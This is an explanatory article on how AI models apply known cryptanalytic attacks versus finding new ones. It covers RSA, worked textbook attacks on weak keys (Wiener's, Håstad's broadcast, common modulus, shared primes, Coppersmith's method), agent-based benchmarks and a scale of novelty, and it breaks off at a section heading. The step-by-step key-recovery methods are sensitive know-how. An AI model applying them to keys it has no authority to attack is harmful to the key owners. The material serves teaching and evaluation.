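# Applying known attacks versus finding new ones: what AI models do in cryptanalysis

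## What is being compared, and what must a reader know first?

Cryptanalysis means finding ways to break cryptographic schemes, the mathematical methods that keep data private and prove who sent it. For a long time, only a small community of human specialists did it. Large language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do some of it too, and they can either apply known attacks or look for new ones.

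Suppose someone shows a model an RSA key. RSA is one of the oldest schemes for encrypting messages with a public key, and the secret half of an RSA key is a number called the secret exponent. The owner of this key chose a very small secret exponent to make decryption faster. Wiener's attack, known for decades, computes the secret exponent from the public half of the key whenever the exponent is small enough. The model has to recognise the situation, remember the attack and write a short program that carries it out. Wiener's attack is an attack template, meaning a published attack with a stated condition on the parameters and a fixed procedure.

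Now suppose the model is given the specification of an unfamiliar signature scheme and told to break it. Nobody has planted a weakness, no textbook lists an attack, and there may be no weakness to find. If the model succeeds, its attack is new in the sense that the published literature on that scheme did not contain it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes such a case, in which one of the company's models found an attack that weakens HAWK, a candidate for a US signature standard.

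The difference matters because of who gets hurt. A tiny secret exponent is the key owner's mistake, and a new key fixes it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) rules out such keys in its *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), which requires a secret exponent more than half as long as the large public number in the key, far too long for Wiener's attack. Following the standard doesn't protect anyone against a new attack on the scheme itself. Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026) point out in *CryptanalysisBench* that such a break affects every system built on the scheme at once and may undo the security of past systems too. Replacing a standard built into hardware and firmware takes years.

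### RSA in small numbers

Rivest, Shamir and Adleman published RSA in 1978 in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems*. To make a key, the owner picks two large primes p and q at random, keeps them secret, and publishes their product N = pq, the modulus. The owner also computes φ(N) = (p − 1)(q − 1), which counts the positive whole numbers below N that share no factor with it, and chooses two exponents, e and d, whose product leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by φ(N). The pair (N, e) is the public key, and d stays secret.

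A sender turns the message into a number M smaller than N and computes the ciphertext C = Mᵉ mod N, where "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. The owner gets M back by computing Cᵈ mod N, which equals Mᵉᵈ mod N. This works because, by Euler's theorem, M raised to the power φ(N) leaves a remainder of 1 if M shares no factor with N. Since ed is one more than a multiple of φ(N), Mᵉᵈ leaves a remainder of M × 1, which is M.

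The 1978 paper has an example small enough to check by hand. With p = 47 and q = 59, N is 2773 and φ(N) is 46 × 58 = 2668. The exponents e = 17 and d = 157 work together because 17 × 157 = 2669, which is one more than 2668. The letters "IT", written as a number, are 920. Squaring 920 four times, taking the remainder mod 2773 each time, gives 635, 1140, 1836 and 1701. The last is 920¹⁶ mod 2773, and multiplying it by 920 and taking the remainder again gives the ciphertext, 948. Decryption computes 948¹⁵⁷ mod 2773, which is 920.

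Anyone can factor 2773 and then compute φ(N) and d as the owner did. Real moduli have at least 2,048 bits, about 617 decimal digits, and nobody has published a practical way to factor one that long if the owner chose the primes well. Boneh (1999), in *Twenty Years of Attacks on the RSA Cryptosystem*, proves that anyone who knows d can quickly compute the factors, and vice versa. Most of the survey covers attacks that do not factor N directly, and Boneh concludes that they mostly show what happens when people use RSA improperly.

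### Ciphers, signatures and lattices

A block cipher uses a single key that both parties share, unlike RSA, which has one key for encrypting and another for decrypting. It scrambles data in fixed-size blocks by repeating a fairly simple step, called a round, many times. AES, the block cipher used almost everywhere, has 10, 12 or 14 rounds, depending on key length. No one has so far broken the full cipher, so cryptanalysts work on versions with fewer rounds, a practice that the Cryptography Engineering blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) describes as standard.

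A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given message and that anyone can check with the matching public key. It shows who signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. RSA can produce signatures by swapping the roles of its exponents. The owner computes S = Mᵈ mod N, and anyone can check that Sᵉ mod N equals M.

A lattice is a regular grid of points, made up of every point one can reach by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of a few starting vectors. Very different starting vectors can describe the same grid. For example, the long, nearly parallel vectors (5, 8) and (8, 13) generate every point with whole-number coordinates, and so do the short vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Lattice reduction is the search for short vectors when one has only long ones. This is easy in two dimensions. In hundreds of dimensions, finding the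 shortest vector is extremely hard, though an algorithm called LLL quickly finds one that is fairly short. Attackers use LLL against badly chosen RSA keys, while designers build schemes such as HAWK on lattice problems that they believe even a quantum computer could not solve.

### What counts as a break

"Broken" covers a range of outcomes. *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest, 1988) ranks them for signatures. The worst is a total break, or key recovery, in which the attacker computes the secret key. In a universal forgery, the attacker can efficiently sign any message without the key. In a selective forgery, the attacker produces a signature on one message chosen beforehand. In an existential forgery, the attacker produces a signature on some message, possibly a meaningless one.

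RSA in the plain form above is vulnerable to existential forgery. A forger can pick any number as the signature, say 920, and apply the public exponent to get 920¹⁷ mod 2773 = 948. So 920 is a valid signature on the message 948, made without d. Real systems prevent this by signing a hash of the message, a short digest computed by a one-way function. The forger would then have to find a message whose digest equals the number computed from the signature, which is infeasible for digests of realistic length.

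An even weaker goal in attacking encryption is distinguishing, which means telling apart two things that should look alike, such as the encryptions of two messages the attacker supplied. This can do harm, because an attacker who knows that a message is either "yes" or "no" can read it by telling the two encryptions apart.

The attacker's powers need stating as well as the goal. Goldwasser and colleagues run from an enemy who sees only the public key to one who can get signatures on messages of their choice, picking each after seeing the answers to the last. Cryptographers fix goal and powers together in a security game, which Shoup (2004) describes as a contest between an adversary and a challenger. The challenger draws fresh secrets, answers the queries that the rules allow and judges the adversary's final answer. For distinguishing games, Wu, in *Cryptographic Definitions*, measures success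 by the adversary's advantage. The challenger sets a hidden bit b to 0 or 1, the adversary outputs a guess b′, and the advantage is

|Pr[b′ = 1 when b = 0] − Pr[b′ = 1 when b = 1]|.

Blind guessing has an advantage of zero, and a scheme is secure if no efficient adversary does noticeably better.

Such a game can run as software, which makes cryptanalysis unusually easy to grade. Fluri and colleagues keep the challenger and all its secrets in a separate container that the attacker can't access, and they re-run each submitted attack against fresh secrets. Because guessing wins a distinguishing game half the time, they require at least 17 wins in 20 games, which guessing would achieve about once in a thousand tries.

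### Attacks that run and attacks on paper

Cryptographers measure the work an attack requires by the approximate number of basic operations, written as a power of two. Adding one to the exponent doubles the work. A machine that performs a billion operations a second would take about 18 minutes to perform 2⁴⁰ operations, nearly 600 years for 2⁶⁴, and some 20 billion years for 2⁸⁹. When designers claim "128 bits of security" for a scheme, they mean that no attack on it takes fewer than about 2¹²⁸ operations. An attack that takes 2⁹⁰ operations disproves that claim, even though nobody can carry it out.

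The number of operations an attack needs can rise steeply from one variant of a scheme to the next. Fluri and colleagues put the best earlier attacks on AES with five, six and seven rounds at about 2¹⁶, 2⁴⁰ and 2¹⁰⁰ operations. The five-round attack finishes in a moment, but the seven-round attack would never finish. Attacks can also need a lot of data. The attack on seven-round AES that Anthropic published in July 2026 takes 2⁸⁹ operations and requires the victim to have first encrypted 2¹⁰⁵ texts of the attacker's choosing.

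Attacks that run and attacks that exist only on paper need different evidence. If an attack runs, anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. An attack on paper depends on an argument. Cryptography Engineering observes that AI models produce plausible but wrong results more readily than correct ones, so human experts still have to check the details. Even a machine-checked proof needs an expert to confirm that it proves the right theorem.

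### Flaws in the design and bugs in the code

A design flaw is a weakness in the scheme as specified, so even a program that follows the specification perfectly will have it. An implementation bug is a weakness in one piece of code that doesn't follow the specification. For example, a loop that processes a message before signing might skip the last block, so an attacker could change that block unnoticed. A patch fixes the bug, but a design flaw may mean withdrawing the scheme. Boneh and Shoup (2016), in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, warn that a single error in specification or programming can leave even the most secure system wide open to attack.

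The two kinds of flaw are very different evidence of a model's skill, though. Finding a coding error such as a skipped block takes careful code reading, which is a software security skill, while finding a design flaw means learning something about the mathematics. Anthropic makes the same distinction. Its model had earlier found coding errors in several major cryptographic libraries, and the company presents finding flaws in the algorithms themselves as a further step.

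The owner of the RSA key with the tiny exponent chose weak parameters. The scheme is sound and the code may be correct, so the key fits neither description.

### How researchers test models

Language models are poor at arithmetic on numbers hundreds of digits long, and most attacks need a lot of it. Researchers therefore run the model as an agent. The model proposes an action, such as creating a file or running a command, and a program carries it out in a sandbox (an isolated computer environment). The output goes back to the model, which then proposes the next action. *AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) allows up to 100 such actions per attempt.

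Many of the test problems come from capture-the-flag (CTF) contests, in which security specialists compete to recover a hidden text called the flag. A typical cryptographic CTF challenge consists of a short program with a deliberate weakness and the output it produced. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the program encrypts the flag twice with the same RSA modulus, using the public exponents 71 and then 101, and prints both ciphertexts. Anyone attempting a challenge knows from the start that an attack exists, whereas a cryptanalyst studying a real scheme does not know whether there is one.

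A model's results also vary from run to run, so testers often report pass@k, the share of problems that the model solves in at least one of k attempts. Wang and colleagues use pass@3. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time has about a 66% chance of solving it at least once in three independent attempts, so scores with different values of k are hard to compare. Pass@k is still a reasonable measure in cryptanalysis, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

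A correct attack alone does not show whether the model worked it out or recalled it from training data. The best available control is to use an attack published after the model's training cutoff, the date after which nothing published is in its training data. Fluri and colleagues included the Korean signature scheme AIMer for this purpose. An efficient attack on its core appeared in May 2026, after the reported cutoffs of the models they tested, so it was very unlikely to be in their training data. This control rules out recall of that paper, but not of the older work it drew on, and it means little if the agent can look up recent work while it runs.

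Many of the models in these tests are reasoning models, which are language models trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. In a common form of this training, the model writes out many attempts at problems with checkable answers, and the training makes the kind of working that led to correct answers more likely. An ordinary language model begins its answer at once, while a reasoning model may first write thousands of words of working, in which it can try an approach, notice that it fails and try another. Some models come in both forms, and Wang and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with and without its thinking mode.

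## How do the textbook attacks on weak RSA keys work?

Over nearly five decades, cryptographers have published dozens of attacks on RSA keys with weak parameters. Some take only a few lines of arithmetic, so running an old script can be enough to break a key. Others take careful mathematical work, because they need a polynomial and a lattice built for the specific case.

### Small public exponents

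Many RSA keys have a small public exponent e because it makes encryption and signature checking fast. The smallest possible value is 3. Boneh gives 65,537 as the recommended value, which requires 17 multiplications, compared with about 1,000 for a random exponent.

With e = 3, an attacker can recover a short message by taking an ordinary cube root, because the ciphertext, M³ mod N, is just M³ when M³ is smaller than N. For example, with the modulus 2773 from the 1978 paper, the message 12 encrypts to 12³ = 1728. More generally, the attack works whenever Mᵉ < N. For e = 3 and a 2,048-bit modulus, that covers any message of up to 682 bits, or 85 characters. For e = 65,537, it covers only the messages 0 and 1. Real systems prevent the attack by padding the message before encryption, filling it out to nearly the length of N, partly with random data.

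Without random padding, even a long message is exposed if the sender encrypts it for several people. Suppose a message M goes to three recipients with different moduli N₁, N₂ and N₃, all with e = 3. An eavesdropper sees the remainders of M³ after division by each modulus. If the moduli share no factors, then by the Chinese remainder theorem only one number below N₁N₂N₃ leaves those three remainders, and the theorem gives a quick way to compute it. Since M is smaller than each modulus, M³ is smaller than their product, so the number must be M³.

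For example, encrypting the message 50 with e = 3 under the moduli 55, 391 and 1189 gives the ciphertexts 40, 271 and 155, which are the remainders of 50³ = 125,000. The only number below 55 × 391 × 1189 = 25,569,445 that leaves those remainders is 125,000, and its cube root is 50. This is the simplest form of Håstad's broadcast attack. In general it needs e ciphertexts of the same message, which are easy to get when e = 3 but practically impossible to get when e = 65,537.

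### Shared moduli and badly chosen primes

An attacker can recover a message without factoring N if the sender encrypts it twice with the same modulus N but different public exponents, e₁ and e₂, that share no factor. In the contest challenge described earlier, the exponents were 71 and 101. The extended Euclidean algorithm finds integers a and b, called Bézout coefficients, such that ae₁ + be₂ = 1. Here 37 × 71 − 26 × 101 = 2627 − 2626 = 1. The attacker raises the first ciphertext to the power 37, raises the second to the power −26 (by first computing its inverse mod N) and multiplies the results mod N. The product is M²⁶²⁷⁻²⁶²⁶ = M, the original message.

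Sharing a modulus between users is worse. If a company gave every employee the same N and a different pair of exponents, to save generating more primes, each employee could factor N with their own pair and compute everyone else's secret exponent. Boneh credits the observation to Simmons and gives the procedure. The number ed − 1 is a multiple of φ(N), so raising any number g that has no factor in common with N to that power leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N. Halving the exponent repeatedly produces square roots of 1, and modulo a product of two primes, 1 has two square roots besides 1 and −1. Either of those two yields a factor of N.

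For example, the 1978 key has modulus 2773 and exponents 17 and 157, so ed − 1 = 2668. Halving that twice gives 667, and 2⁶⁶⁷ mod 2773 is 471. The square of 471 is 221,841, which is 80 × 2773 + 1. So 2773 divides 471² − 1 = 470 × 472, and the greatest common divisor (gcd) of 470 and 2773 is 47, one of the two primes. A random base g (here 2) works at least half the time, so an attacker needs only a few tries.

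Two different moduli can also share a prime. Euclid's algorithm finds the gcd of two 2,048-bit moduli almost instantly, and if they share one prime, the gcd is that prime. For example, suppose the moduli are 2773 = 47 × 59 and 2867 = 47 × 61. Their difference is 94, dividing 2773 by 94 leaves a remainder of 47, and 47 divides 94. The gcd is therefore 47, which factors both moduli and breaks both keys.

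This happens in practice because some devices generate keys with too little randomness. A router that makes its key right after its first startup may pick the same first prime as another router of the same model. For *Mining Your Ps and Qs* (2012), Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues scanned the internet for such failures. They found 29 million machines with an open port for secure web connections (HTTPS) and 23 million with one for remote logins (SSH). Of the certificates that carry web servers' public keys, 0.75% shared a whole key with another because of poor randomness, and the team suspected that a further 1.70% came from the same faulty software. *Weak Keys Remain Widespread in Network Devices*, by Hastings, Fried and Heninger, reports that two academic groups computed the private keys of 0.5% of HTTPS hosts in 2012.

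Hastings and colleagues later collected 81 million distinct RSA keys and factored 313,000 of them, according to *Factoring RSA Keys in the IoT Era*. A method called batch gcd avoids comparing every pair of keys, which would take more than three quadrillion gcds for a set that size. The attacker multiplies all the moduli into one product P. For each modulus N, the attacker takes the remainder of P after division by N² and divides it by N. The result is the product of all the other moduli, reduced mod N, and its gcd with N is greater than 1 only if N shares a prime with one of them. Organising the multiplications and divisions as a tree keeps the total work only a little more than proportional to the number of keys.

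RSA keys that share a prime have become rarer. In random samples of 10 million keys, Bitsight's *The Impact of Flawed Pseudorandom Number Generators in Network Devices* found more than 20,000 such keys in 2015 and just over 1,200 in 2021.

A single modulus can be weak by itself if its primes are too close together. Fermat's factoring method uses the identity

N = ((p + q)/2)² − ((p − q)/2)².

The attacker tries whole numbers a, starting just above the square root of N, until a² − N is a perfect square. For N = 8927 the search starts at 95, and 95² − 8927 = 98 is not a square. Next, 96² − 8927 = 289 = 17², so the primes are 96 + 17 = 113 and 96 − 17 = 79. The search is short if p and q differ by not much more than the fourth root of N, but too long to finish for two random primes of realistic size. Boneh mentions a similar weakness: if all prime factors of p − 1 are smaller than some bound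 B, an attacker can factor N in time less than B³.

A gcd also exposes the key when a signing device makes a mistake. To sign about four times faster, many devices compute the signature modulo p and modulo q separately and then combine the results. If a glitch corrupts only the computation modulo q, the faulty signature S satisfies Sᵉ = M mod p but not mod q, so the gcd of Sᵉ − M and N is p. The attacker must know M, the exact number the device signed, so random padding stops this attack. Checking each signature before sending it also stops the attack.

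### Wiener's attack on small secret exponents

A small secret exponent d makes decryption and signing faster, which is useful on a smart card with a slow processor. Boneh estimates a speedup of at least 10 times for a 1,024-bit modulus. *Cryptanalysis of Short RSA Secret Exponents* (Wiener, 1989) showed that anyone can recover d from the public key if d has less than about a quarter as many bits as the modulus N.

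Since ed leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by φ(N), there is a whole number k such that

ed − kφ(N) = 1.

The attacker knows e and N but not d, k or φ(N). However, φ(N) is close to N, since it equals N − p − q + 1. If the larger prime p is less than twice the smaller prime q, then q < √N and p + q < 3q < 3√N, so N and φ(N) differ by less than 3√N.

Replacing φ(N) with N in the first equation suggests that e/N should be close to the unknown fraction k/d. The gap between them is

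k/d − e/N = (kN − ed)/(dN) = (k(N − φ(N)) − 1)/(dN) < 3k√N/(dN) = 3k/(d√N).

Because e is smaller than φ(N), k must be smaller than d. Now suppose that d < N^(1/4)/3. Then 3k < 3d < N^(1/4), and the gap is less than

N^(1/4)/(d√N) = 1/(dN^(1/4)) < 1/(3d²).

If a fraction k/d in lowest terms lies within 1/(2d²) of a number, then it is one of that number's convergents, by a classical theorem about continued fractions. Convergents are unusually good approximations that Euclid's algorithm produces. Here k/d is in lowest terms because any common factor of k and d would divide ed − kφ(N), which is 1. So k/d is a convergent of e/N, and the attacker can compute all the convergents from the public key. There are at most a few thousand, even for a 2,048-bit modulus.

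The Wikipedia article *Wiener's attack* uses the key N = 90581, e = 17993. Euclid's algorithm begins

90581 = 5 × 17993 + 616
17993 = 29 × 616 + 129
616 = 4 × 129 + 100.

Stopping after each of the quotients 5, 29 and 4 in turn gives the convergents. The first is 1/5, the second is 1/(5 + 1/29) = 29/146, and the third is 117/589.

The attacker tests each convergent as a guess for k/d. For 1/5, the guess is k = 1 and d = 5, so φ(N) should be (17993 × 5 − 1)/1 = 89964. Then p + q = N − φ(N) + 1 = 618. Half of 618 is 309, and 309² − 90581 = 4900 = 70², so the primes are 309 − 70 = 239 and 309 + 70 = 379. Their product is N = 90581, which confirms that d = 5 is the secret exponent. The attacker can reject a wrong guess such as 29/146 at once, because the formula for φ(N) gives 2,626,977/29, which is not a whole number.

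Here N^(1/4)/3 is about 5.78, so d = 5 is just inside the bound. For a 2,048-bit modulus, the bound is a 511-bit number, so d can be inside it and still be far too large to find by trying every value.

A script that tests only the convergents of e/N can miss a weak key if d was chosen using the least common multiple of p − 1 and q − 1 instead of φ(N). Key generators may do this because decryption still works. Wiener covers this case with the example N = 8927, e = 2621 and d = 5. The fraction that reveals the key is 3/10, but the convergents of 2621/8927 start 0, 1/3, 2/7, 5/17 and never include it. Wiener's original procedure succeeds because, at every other step, it adds one to the latest quotient before forming the guess.

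Boneh and Durfee (2000), in *Cryptanalysis of RSA with Private Key d Less Than N^0.292*, raised the limit on d from N^0.25 to N^0.292 by using lattice reduction instead of continued fractions. They hoped their approach would eventually reach N^0.5.

### Coppersmith's method

Breaking RSA often means solving a polynomial equation modulo N. Decrypting a ciphertext C with e = 3, for example, means finding a root of x³ − C mod N. Such equations are hard to solve in general without the factors of N. Without the modulus, whole-number solutions are easy to find, because an attacker can compute the roots numerically and round them. *Small Solutions to Polynomial Equations, and Low Exponent RSA Vulnerabilities* (Coppersmith, 1997) shows how to turn the hard problem into the easy one when the root is small enough.

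Galbraith (2012), in *Coppersmith's Method and Related Applications*, has an example that fits on a page. Let N = 10001 and

F(x) = x³ + 10x² + 5000x − 222.

The attacker wants a small x for which F(x) is a multiple of 10001. The number 4 is such a root, since F(4) = 20002, but nobody can see that by solving F(x) = 0, because F(4) isn't zero. Now consider G(x) = 10001x − 2F(x), which works out to

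G(x) = −2x³ − 20x² + x + 444.

Both parts of G are multiples of 10001 at the root x = 4, so G(4) is too. The coefficients of G are small enough that G(4) is at most 128 + 320 + 4 + 444 = 896 in absolute value, and the only multiple of 10001 that small is zero. So 4 is a root of G over the whole numbers, and ordinary root-finding can find it.

This reasoning works for any polynomial whose terms, at the root, add up to less than N. Howgrave-Graham stated the condition in this simple form, and both Boneh and Galbraith use his version of the method. The remaining step, finding a polynomial like G, uses lattice reduction.

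Let F be a polynomial of degree 3 whose first coefficient is 1, with a root mod N no larger than some bound X. The polynomials N, Nx and Nx² are multiples of N for every x, so they share F's root trivially. Any sum of whole-number multiples of these three and F shares it as well. To measure size, the attacker writes a polynomial a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ as the vector (a₀, a₁X, a₂X², a₃X³), whose entries show how large each term can get at the root. The four polynomials become the rows

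```
N     0     0     0
0     NX    0     0
0     0     NX²   0
a₀    a₁X   a₂X²  X³
```

and the polynomials that share the root form the lattice these rows generate. A short vector in it is a polynomial with small terms.

For a matrix with n rows, LLL finds a vector whose length is about the determinant to the power 1/n, apart from a factor that depends only on n. The determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries, here N × NX × NX² × X³ = N³X⁶. With four rows, the vector's length is therefore about N^(3/4)X^(3/2). The attack works only if this is less than N, which means X^(3/2) < N^(1/4), or X < N^(1/6). For a 1,000-bit modulus, the attack with the simplest lattice finds roots of up to about 166 bits.

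The limit is so low because three of the four rows have a full factor of N, which leaves little room below N. Adding xF(x) and x²F(x), which share F(x)'s root, gives two more rows without a factor of N and raises the limit to N^(1/5).

Coppersmith's further step was to use powers of F. If F(x) is a multiple of N at the root, then F(x)² is a multiple of N², and so are N × F(x) and N² itself. Working modulo N² means that the short polynomial only has to stay below N², which is far easier. More generally, the attacker chooses a number h and takes the polynomials

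N^(h−1−j) × xⁱ × F(x)ʲ, for i = 0, 1, 2 and j = 0, 1, …, h − 1.

At the root, all 3h of them are multiples of N^(h−1). On average a row now carries only half of that power of N, and the average power of X on the diagonal is (3h − 1)/2. LLL finds a vector of length about N^((h−1)/2)X^((3h−1)/2), which has to be less than N^(h−1). Rearranging gives

X < N^((h−1)/(3h−1)).

For h = 2, the exponent is 1/5, the same as before. It rises to 1/4 for h = 3 and 9/29 (about 0.31) for h = 10, and approaches 1/3 as h grows. For a polynomial of degree δ, the limit is N^(1/δ).

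Measured results follow these formulas closely. Ryan tested the case e = 3 with a 1,000-bit modulus in *Solving Multivariate Coppersmith Problems with Known Moduli*, and recorded how many unknown bits each lattice could recover in at least half of 30 random trials. A lattice with four rows recovered 166 bits, one with six rows recovered 199, and one with nine rows recovered 249. A lattice with 61 rows recovered 322 bits, close to the theoretical limit of 333, in about 19 seconds. Larger roots take longer to recover, and the last few bits add the most time.

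### Messages and primes that the attacker partly knows

Coppersmith's standard application is a message that is mostly predictable. In his example, a daily message starts with the date and the words "The secret key for the day is", and only the key at the end changes. The attacker writes the message as B + x, where B is the known part and x the unknown. With e = 3 the ciphertext is C = (B + x)³ mod N, so x is a small root of

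F(x) = (B + x)³ − C mod N.

The degree is 3, so the method finds x if x is less than N^(1/3), which means the unknown part is less than a third as long as N. Taking a cube root would not work, because the known part makes the whole message far too long.

Galbraith applies this to a 128-bit AES key that the sender pads with a fixed string of ones to fill a 1,024-bit block. The unknown part is only an eighth of the length of N, so even the four-row lattice should be enough. A smaller example uses a 31-digit modulus and a 10-bit key. LLL returns a polynomial with the factor x − 987, so the key is 987.

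A longer modulus can make such a message easier to attack, as Coppersmith points out. The attack can recover the unknown part if it is less than about a third as long as the modulus. For a 512-bit modulus the limit is about 171 bits, so the attack can't recover an unknown part of 250 bits. It can if the modulus is lengthened to 1,024 bits, because the limit rises to about 341.

Coppersmith's method also strengthens older attacks. A sender might try to prevent the broadcast attack by adding a different number to the message for each recipient. Håstad proved in *Solving Simultaneous Modular Equations of Low Degree* that this doesn't help if the attacker knows the numbers. His proof requires more than e(e + 1)/2 ciphertexts, or at least seven when e = 3. Boneh gives a later proof that uses Coppersmith's method and needs only four.

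Short random padding doesn't make a message secure either. Suppose a sender encrypts the same message twice with e = 3, adding a few fresh random bits each time. The attacker combines the two ciphertext equations to eliminate the message, leaving an equation of degree 9 in the difference between the paddings. Coppersmith's method solves it if the padding is shorter than a ninth of the length of N. With the difference known, the message is the only unknown in both equations, and the attacker recovers it by computing the gcd of the two polynomials. This last step is Franklin and Reiter's earlier attack on messages with a known relation.

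With a small change, the method factors N when part of a prime has leaked. If an attacker knows an approximation p̃ to p, then p̃ + x ≡ 0 (mod p) for some small x. The attacker doesn't know the modulus p, but can build a lattice using N, which is a multiple of p. In Galbraith's example, N = 16803551 and p̃ = 2830. The lattice's rows come from the polynomials N, p̃ + x, x(p̃ + x) and x²(p̃ + x). Lattice reduction gives a short polynomial with the root 7, so p = 2837. The method works if the attacker has roughly the top half of the bits of p.

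### The four steps of applying a template

To use any of these templates, an attacker must first recognise which condition the key or message meets. They must then check the bound, because a template that applies in principle may fail if a number is slightly too large. Next, they instantiate the template by putting in the actual numbers and equations of the case. Finally, they execute it with code that gives the right answer in the time available.

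For a shared prime, these steps are almost the same. Anyone with two moduli can quickly compute their gcd, which shows whether they share a prime. Wiener's attack is nearly as simple. The attacker looks for a public exponent about as long as N, since a very small d usually makes e large. The attacker cannot check the bound on d beforehand but can run the attack to see whether it succeeds. The attack needs only e and N, and it runs Euclid's algorithm with a test after each step. The main choice left is whether to allow for the least common multiple.

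Using these attacks mostly means recognising a key's weakness and looking up how to exploit it. The textbook chapter *Attacks on RSA* lists five of them in a table that pairs each weakness with a key idea, such as "Small private exponent" with "Convergents of e/n reveal d".

Coppersmith's method takes more work at every step. It requires an equation with a small unknown, which the attacker may have to derive from a program or a leak. De Micheli and Heninger's *Survey* helps attackers recognize such cases by sorting the techniques for recovering keys from partial information according to the structure of what leaked. The bound depends on the degree of the polynomial, which can change when the same problem is written as a different polynomial. To instantiate the method, the attacker must choose X and decide how many powers and multiples of F to include. The method can't find the root if there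 are too few, and the lattice reduction takes too long if there are too many.

Choosing the polynomials gets much harder with two or more unknowns. Coppersmith gives the example of a message that contains an unknown key in the middle and an unknown password at the end, with known text around them. Each unknown adds terms to the polynomials, and each new term adds a column to the matrix, so the attacker needs combinations of polynomials that share as many terms as possible. Different equations need different combinations, and finding good ones has been its own research subject. For a related problem from 2001 that involves inverses modulo a prime, cryptographers published better combinations in 2014, 2018, 2019 and 2023.

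The general method for several unknowns is also not guaranteed to work, because LLL may return polynomials that are too closely related to determine the root. Coppersmith later showed that an efficient method guaranteed to find small roots in two unknowns would solve an NP-complete problem, and most researchers believe no efficient method exists for such problems. In practice, attackers run the method and check whether it worked.

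### What software already does without AI

Contest players automated the simple attacks long ago. RsaCtfTool, a free program, takes one or more public keys, and a ciphertext if there is one, and tries about 50 methods. These include Wiener's attack, Boneh and Durfee's improvement on it, Håstad's broadcast attack, common moduli, shared primes and Fermat's method. It also looks the modulus up in an online database of factored numbers and checks it against primes from past contests. The user doesn't have to recognise the weakness, because the program can run every attack with a time limit. So a model that breaks a key with Wiener's attack has done nothing a script couldn't, except perhaps find the key and ciphertext in a contest problem written as source code.

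Coppersmith's method with one unknown is almost as easy to use. SageMath, a free mathematics system, has a built-in function for it. The user has to write down the polynomial and a bound on the root, but the software builds the lattice.

Solving equations with several unknowns took longer to automate. Jochemsz and May published a general method for one equation in 2006, and Meers and Nowakowski extended automation to systems of equations in 2023, but specialists could often do better by hand. Ryan replaced most of that manual work with algorithms. One algorithm takes a set of allowed terms and computes the best possible collection of polynomials from the original equations. Another then searches this collection for a smaller part that still contains the short vectors, which speeds up the lattice reduction.

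Ryan tested the approach on 14 problems that specialists had studied. It recovered larger roots than the best earlier method on four of them and equally large roots on the other ten. With a 1,000-bit modulus, it recovered a 275-bit secret exponent using a lattice of 63 rows, while the earlier method needed 75 rows. Wiener's bound for that modulus is about 248 bits.

The resulting program, cuso, is meant for contest players as well as researchers. *Solving Multivariate Coppersmith Problems with Known Moduli* (2025), its release page at the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), includes an example that recovers a 136-bit secret exponent from a 512-bit modulus, slightly beyond the reach of Wiener's attack. The user enters only two equations, 1 + k(p − 1)(q − 1) = 0 mod e and N = pq, and upper and lower limits for p, q and k. The program chooses the polynomials, builds and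 reduces the lattice and returns the roots, so the user doesn't need to know how Boneh and Durfee's attack works.

The automation has limits. A smaller lattice doesn't always make an attack faster, because choosing the polynomials can take longer than reducing the lattice. In one RSA problem with small exponents modulo p and q, Ryan's search cut the lattice from 177 rows to 89, but the whole attack took about two hours instead of five minutes. The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of unknowns. The search works poorly on equations with no modulus and on problems where the attacker knows no multiple of the modulus. It also can't find attacks that take several stages, where one lattice reveals part of the secret and a second uses that part to find the rest. The user still has to notice that a key or program leaks something and turn the leak into equations with a small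 enough unknown.

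## When does an attack count as new?

Someone can find a new attack without inventing any mathematics, by spotting a leak that nobody had noticed, writing it as an equation and giving it to a program such as cuso. A five-level scale describes such a result better than the labels "new" and "not new", which leave out how much the solver contributed.

| Level | What the literature already contains | What the solver adds |
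|---|---|---|
| Recall | The attack on this very scheme or key | Nothing beyond memory |
| Template with new numbers | An attack whose stated condition the target meets | The numbers, and code that runs |
| Adapted template | An attack on a related scheme, which fails here as written | A change to at least one step of the argument |
| Recombination | The tools, but no attack that joins them in this way | The choice of tools and the links between them |
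| New principle | Neither the attack nor the fact or method behind it | A fact or method that later attacks can use |

Reciting Wiener's attack, or the factors of the textbook key 90581, takes only recall. Breaking a freshly made key with a small d means applying a known template to new numbers. Boneh and Durfee's improvement was a recombination when it appeared, because it solved the equation behind Wiener's attack with Coppersmith's lattices. Cryptographers still work on that equation, and *Private key sieves for improved attacks on RSA* (2026) starts from it.

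Running the published procedure exactly as written shows whether a known attack needs adapting, but the answer may depend on which publication the solver knows. For example, with the key N = 8927, e = 2621, a solver who knows only a script for the convergents of e/N has to change the script, while one who remembers Wiener's paper can follow its procedure as written.

### New to the solver, new to the world

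The same attack can therefore belong at different levels for different solvers. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the philosopher Margaret Boden (2009) calls an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, no matter how many others had it before. She calls it historically creative if nobody had it before.

Rediscovery falls between applying a known attack and finding a new one, because the attack is new only to the solver. Differential cryptanalysis, which tracks how a difference between two inputs spreads through the rounds of a cipher, is a famous case. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it around 1990. In 1994 Coppersmith revealed that IBM's designers had known the method since 1974 and kept it secret, but this did not hurt Biham and Shamir's reputation as cryptanalysts.

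Someone who relies on a scheme cares whether an attack is new to the world. Boden advises anyone who wants to know what a solver can do to study psychological creativity, which includes historical creativity. A model that rediscovers an attack without recalling it has shown the same ability as one that finds it first.

Boden also sorts creative ideas by whether they come from combining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, exploring an accepted style of thinking, or, most rarely, changing the rules of that style. These correspond fairly well to recombination, adapted templates and new principles. Boden concedes that no clear line separates exploring a style from changing it, because even a trivial rule change allows something that was impossible before. The scale for attacks has no clear lines either, and where a case in the middle belongs depends heavily on what the solver understood.

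### A variant of RSA that defeats Wiener's procedure

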